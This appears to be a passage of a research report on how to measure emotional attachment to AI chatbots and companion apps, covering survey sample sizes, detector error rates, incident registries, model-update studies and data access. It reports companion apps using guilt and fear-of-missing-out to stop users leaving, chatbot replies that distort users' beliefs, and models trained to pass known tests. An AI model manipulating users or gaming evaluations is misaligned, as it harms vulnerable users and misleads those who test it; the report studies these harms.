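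These reports will not include the number of attached users. Referral counts will also be hard to interpret, because a company can make more referrals by detecting distress better. If two apps each have 1,000 users in crisis, and one detects 900 of them while the other detects 300, the first will report three times as many referrals and may look three times as dangerous.

Surveys by academics and newspapers reach people who use any chatbot, but so far they have mostly asked about emotional support. Nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for mental health help, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress, according to Gawel (2026), *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*. YouGov, working with the Washington Post and Elon University, interviewed 4,000 American adults in May 2026 and then drew a sample of 1,000 regular AI users. Among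 respondents, 27% took personal, emotional or social questions to chatbots, according to the Korean news report 김 (2026), *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*. Neither result shows how many people would struggle to stop.

### Counting a rare condition

If 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users are attached by OpenAI's definition, a random sample of 1,000 users will contain 1.5 attached users on average. There is a 22% chance that the sample will contain none and a 19% chance that it will contain three or more, which would make the estimate at least twice the true rate. Two identical surveys run in the same week could therefore show opposite trends by chance.

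The sample size needed for a given margin of error is:

sample size = 1.96² × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 95% confidence level. For a prevalence of 0.0015 and a margin of 0.0005 (0.05 percentage points), the formula gives about 23,000 people. A sample that size would include only about 35 cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.20%, researchers would need far more people, about 110,000 in each of two surveys.

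Companies have enough users to avoid this difficulty, but they face another. The table shows what would happen if a company screened a million users with an automated detector that had 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Attached | Not attached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flagged users, or one in eight, would be attached. A company that published the share of users flagged would report 1.14%, nearly eight times the true rate. If it sent every flagged user a message about emotional dependence, seven in eight would receive it by mistake.

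OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but its announcement doesn't give the detector's error rates. If 0.15% is simply the share of users flagged, the specificity must be at least about 99.85%, because otherwise false positives alone would exceed that share. The true rate could still fall anywhere in a wide range. It would be about 0.05% with 99.9% specificity and 95% sensitivity, and about 0.28% with 99.99% specificity and 50% sensitivity. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing the two error rates.

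### Repeated surveys linked to usage data

Researchers could ask a new sample the same questions every year, as South Korea has done for internet addiction since 2004, and ask permission to link the answers to usage records. This would address the lack of a standard questionnaire, which slowed research on gaming, and the long wait for survey answers matched to usage records, which occurred with Facebook.

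The cost of a survey depends mainly on the number of respondents. At an invented price of $10 per completed questionnaire, surveying 23,000 people would cost $230,000 before any analysis. A detector could reduce the cost by helping researchers choose whom to interview. If they interviewed 500 of the people flagged in the table and 5,000 of those not flagged, they should find about 62 attached people in the first group and probably none in the second. They would learn fairly cheaply how often the detector's flags are correct, but very little about how many cases it misses.

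Chat records can contain confessions, medical details and the names of people who never agreed to take part in research. For many questions, researchers don't need the text. Hours of use, time of day, model version and the number of different characters a person talks to would be enough to show whether someone who reports losing control over their use also talks to one companion until four in the morning.

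Asking for consent biases the sample, as it did when Character.AI users chose whether to donate their chats. If the kind of person who agrees to share data changes from year to year, the measured rate in an annual survey could rise or fall even if nobody's attachment did.

### Incident registries

A registry would bring scattered complaints sooner to someone who can compare them. Megan Garcia, the Raine family and the Replika users who posted about their distress described their experiences in different places, and researchers had to piece their accounts together from lawsuits and forums. Consumer Reports argues that this matters more for personalised products, because each user gets a different experience and tests on average users can miss harm to a small group.

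Checking reports takes much more work than collecting them. Staff have to remove duplicates, ask for missing details and decide what to do when the company disputes a report. They also have to protect people described in reports that someone else filed. For example, a mother might report her adult son's relationship with a chatbot and include messages he never meant anyone to see. A registry could publish only counts and short summaries, and let researchers apply to see the details.

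Like calls to a gambling helpline, reports have to be compared with the number of users. Suppose a general chatbot with 900 million users receives 1,000 reports and a companion app with 2 million users receives 200. The companion app has a fifth as many reports but about 90 times as many per user. Publicity also distorts the numbers. After a well-known lawsuit, people may report events from years earlier, which will look like a sudden outbreak in the registry. The registry is best used to decide what to study next, because even thousands of reports cannot show what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

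### Comparisons around model updates

OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. That is hardly enough time to design a study, get ethical approval and recruit people who are still using the old model. With three months' notice, researchers could measure users' loneliness, sleep and time with friends before the change, then again one month and six months after it, to learn whether they recover.

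The comparison would be stronger if the company moved users to the new model at randomly assigned times. Users still on the old model would serve as a control group, as colleges without Facebook did in the study of its early spread. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to the effects found in the larger Facebook and Instagram experiment. Few universities could recruit that many users of one product, but a large company could do so in a day.

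OpenAI already does part of this. Before releasing GPT-5.1, it ran A/B tests, giving different users different versions at the same time, and checked how often each version responded badly to signs of emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) notes that the results had wide error bars because bad responses were rare. A short questionnaire on loneliness would have less of this problem because every participant gives an informative answer.

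Running two models side by side costs money, and an old model may have safety faults that the company wants to remove quickly. The questionnaire also requires consent, which ordinary A/B tests usually lack. The privacy risk is smaller than with chat records because researchers need only the answers and the date of each user's switch.

The results could still mislead. Sadness over a changed companion would not show that the relationship was harmful, and people who leave in protest may stop answering the questionnaires. A retirement announced well in advance might also cause less distress than a sudden one, in which case the study would underestimate the distress when a company goes bankrupt.

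### Testing what companions do

In 2025 De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 real goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In roughly 40% of cases, the companion's reply used a tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or a hint at something they would miss. In experiments, some of these tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so a companion can evidently work without them.

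This kind of test addresses the delay seen with gambling machines, where regulators could have counted near misses from the reel layouts. Governments can turn such measurements into rules, as Britain did when it banned gambling games from celebrating losses. The test takes few resources, since 1,000 scripted goodbyes are enough to estimate a rate of 40% to within about 3 percentage points, and testers could repeat it after each update. They can use invented users, so there is almost no risk to privacy.

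Companies run similar tests on their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among its tests for users under 18 and reports that Astra did better than its predecessor. According to the card, these tests use unusually difficult conversations, so the scores do not show how often bad responses occur in ordinary use.

A model can do worse than its predecessor on a difficult test but better in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than GPT-5 Thinking on emotional reliance in difficult conversations (0.785 against 0.812). It did better in early measurements with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result. A regulator who looked only at the difficult test would have discouraged what may have been an improvement.

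Tests can also miss what they were designed to find. A companion that remembers a year of nightly conversations with someone may respond differently from one that a tester started using ten minutes ago. Companies can train a model to pass a known test, and an app could stop pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye but pressure them to return with a notification the next morning. Testers would need to keep some scripts secret and change them often. Even an accurate result would not show whether hearing "I'll miss you" harms anyone.

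### Audited access for researchers

Under this design, approved researchers would work with a company's usage data in a secure system, and an independent auditor would check that the data were complete. This would address the best-documented cause of past delay, which is that companies kept the evidence to themselves. Harrigan and Dixon had to use freedom of information law to see the design documents for slot machines, and the public learned of Meta's Project Mercury only through a lawsuit.

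The auditor is essential because researchers can't easily tell what a company has left out of its data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to outside researchers omitted about half of its American users. The researchers were already using the data, and nothing in it had looked obviously wrong.

Audited access would probably cost more than any of the other designs, since it needs secure computers, legal agreements, engineers who can explain the data and an auditor the company does not choose. It also carries the greatest privacy risk, because a leak of companion chats could expose someone's sexual history or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic reduces this risk in its own research by having software group conversations and summarise each group, so no researcher sees a particular person's chat. Outsiders could do the same, but they would depend on the software's classifications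 and would need to check a sample of them against conversations that users had agreed to share.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent. It lets approved researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A companion app with 2 million users falls far below that threshold, although its users may be much more attached to it than people are to a search engine. For AI companions, hours of use per person would be a better criterion than the number of users.

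Access to a company's data could also bias research towards the questions that data can answer. Usage records show when a man talks to his chatbot, but not whether he has stopped phoning his brother. Researchers who depend on a company for data may hesitate to publish results it dislikes, so the company should not be able to withdraw access or veto a paper.

### Recording the model version

Every record, from a survey answer to an incident report, should include the exact model version, because versions only weeks apart can behave differently. On OpenAI's difficult test conversations for emotional reliance, where 1 is a perfect score, the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.688. The 3 October version scored 0.986, and GPT-5.1 Instant, from 12 November, scored 0.945. The rate of bad responses therefore fell from about 31% to 1.4%, then rose to 5.5%, within three months.

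The first two versions were both publicly named "GPT-5 Instant", so a researcher who recorded only that name would have combined data from a model that failed almost one test in three with data from one that failed about one in seventy. Participants in a four-week trial that began in mid-September would have changed models partway through, and might have attributed the change in the chatbot's manner to their own mood.

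Only the company's records can show which model produced each response. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was sending some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so the model a user reports choosing may not have written the most important replies. The records should also include whether memory was on, whether the user was typing or speaking, and which personality or character was active.

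Old and new test scores may not be comparable even when they are labeled with version numbers. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the tests and scoring methods change over time, and its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI first released. To find out whether models are getting better, a tester would have to keep a fixed set of conversations and run it on every version before that version becomes unavailable.

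### Measuring benefits as well

A monitoring system that records only harm will make the products people care about least look best. Suppose that among 1,000 users of a warm companion, three become dependent and 200 become less lonely. Among 1,000 users of a colder version, one becomes dependent and 80 become less lonely. An incident registry would show that the colder version had a third as many cases of dependence, but not that it made 120 fewer people less lonely. Reasonable people could prefer either version, depending on how badly the dependent users fare and how long the relief from loneliness lasts.

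In the Elon University survey, half of those who took personal questions to chatbots said talking to AI made them feel better when they were stressed or upset. People in severe distress are especially likely to seek help from AI, so a remedy that makes chatbots more distant could affect them most. Some may have nobody else to talk to at the time, while others may be putting off calling a doctor.

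Satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of benefit, however. Anthropic found that users gave more thumbs up than usual to conversations that could have distorted their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not match their own values, for example by sending a former partner a message it had written. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly.

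Researchers should therefore follow up on benefits some months later and ask about more than the chatbot. The same short questionnaire could cover loneliness, sleep, time with friends, comfort from the chatbot and failed attempts to cut down. Reporting these answers separately would show whether a person who feels comforted in March is spending more or less time with other people by September.
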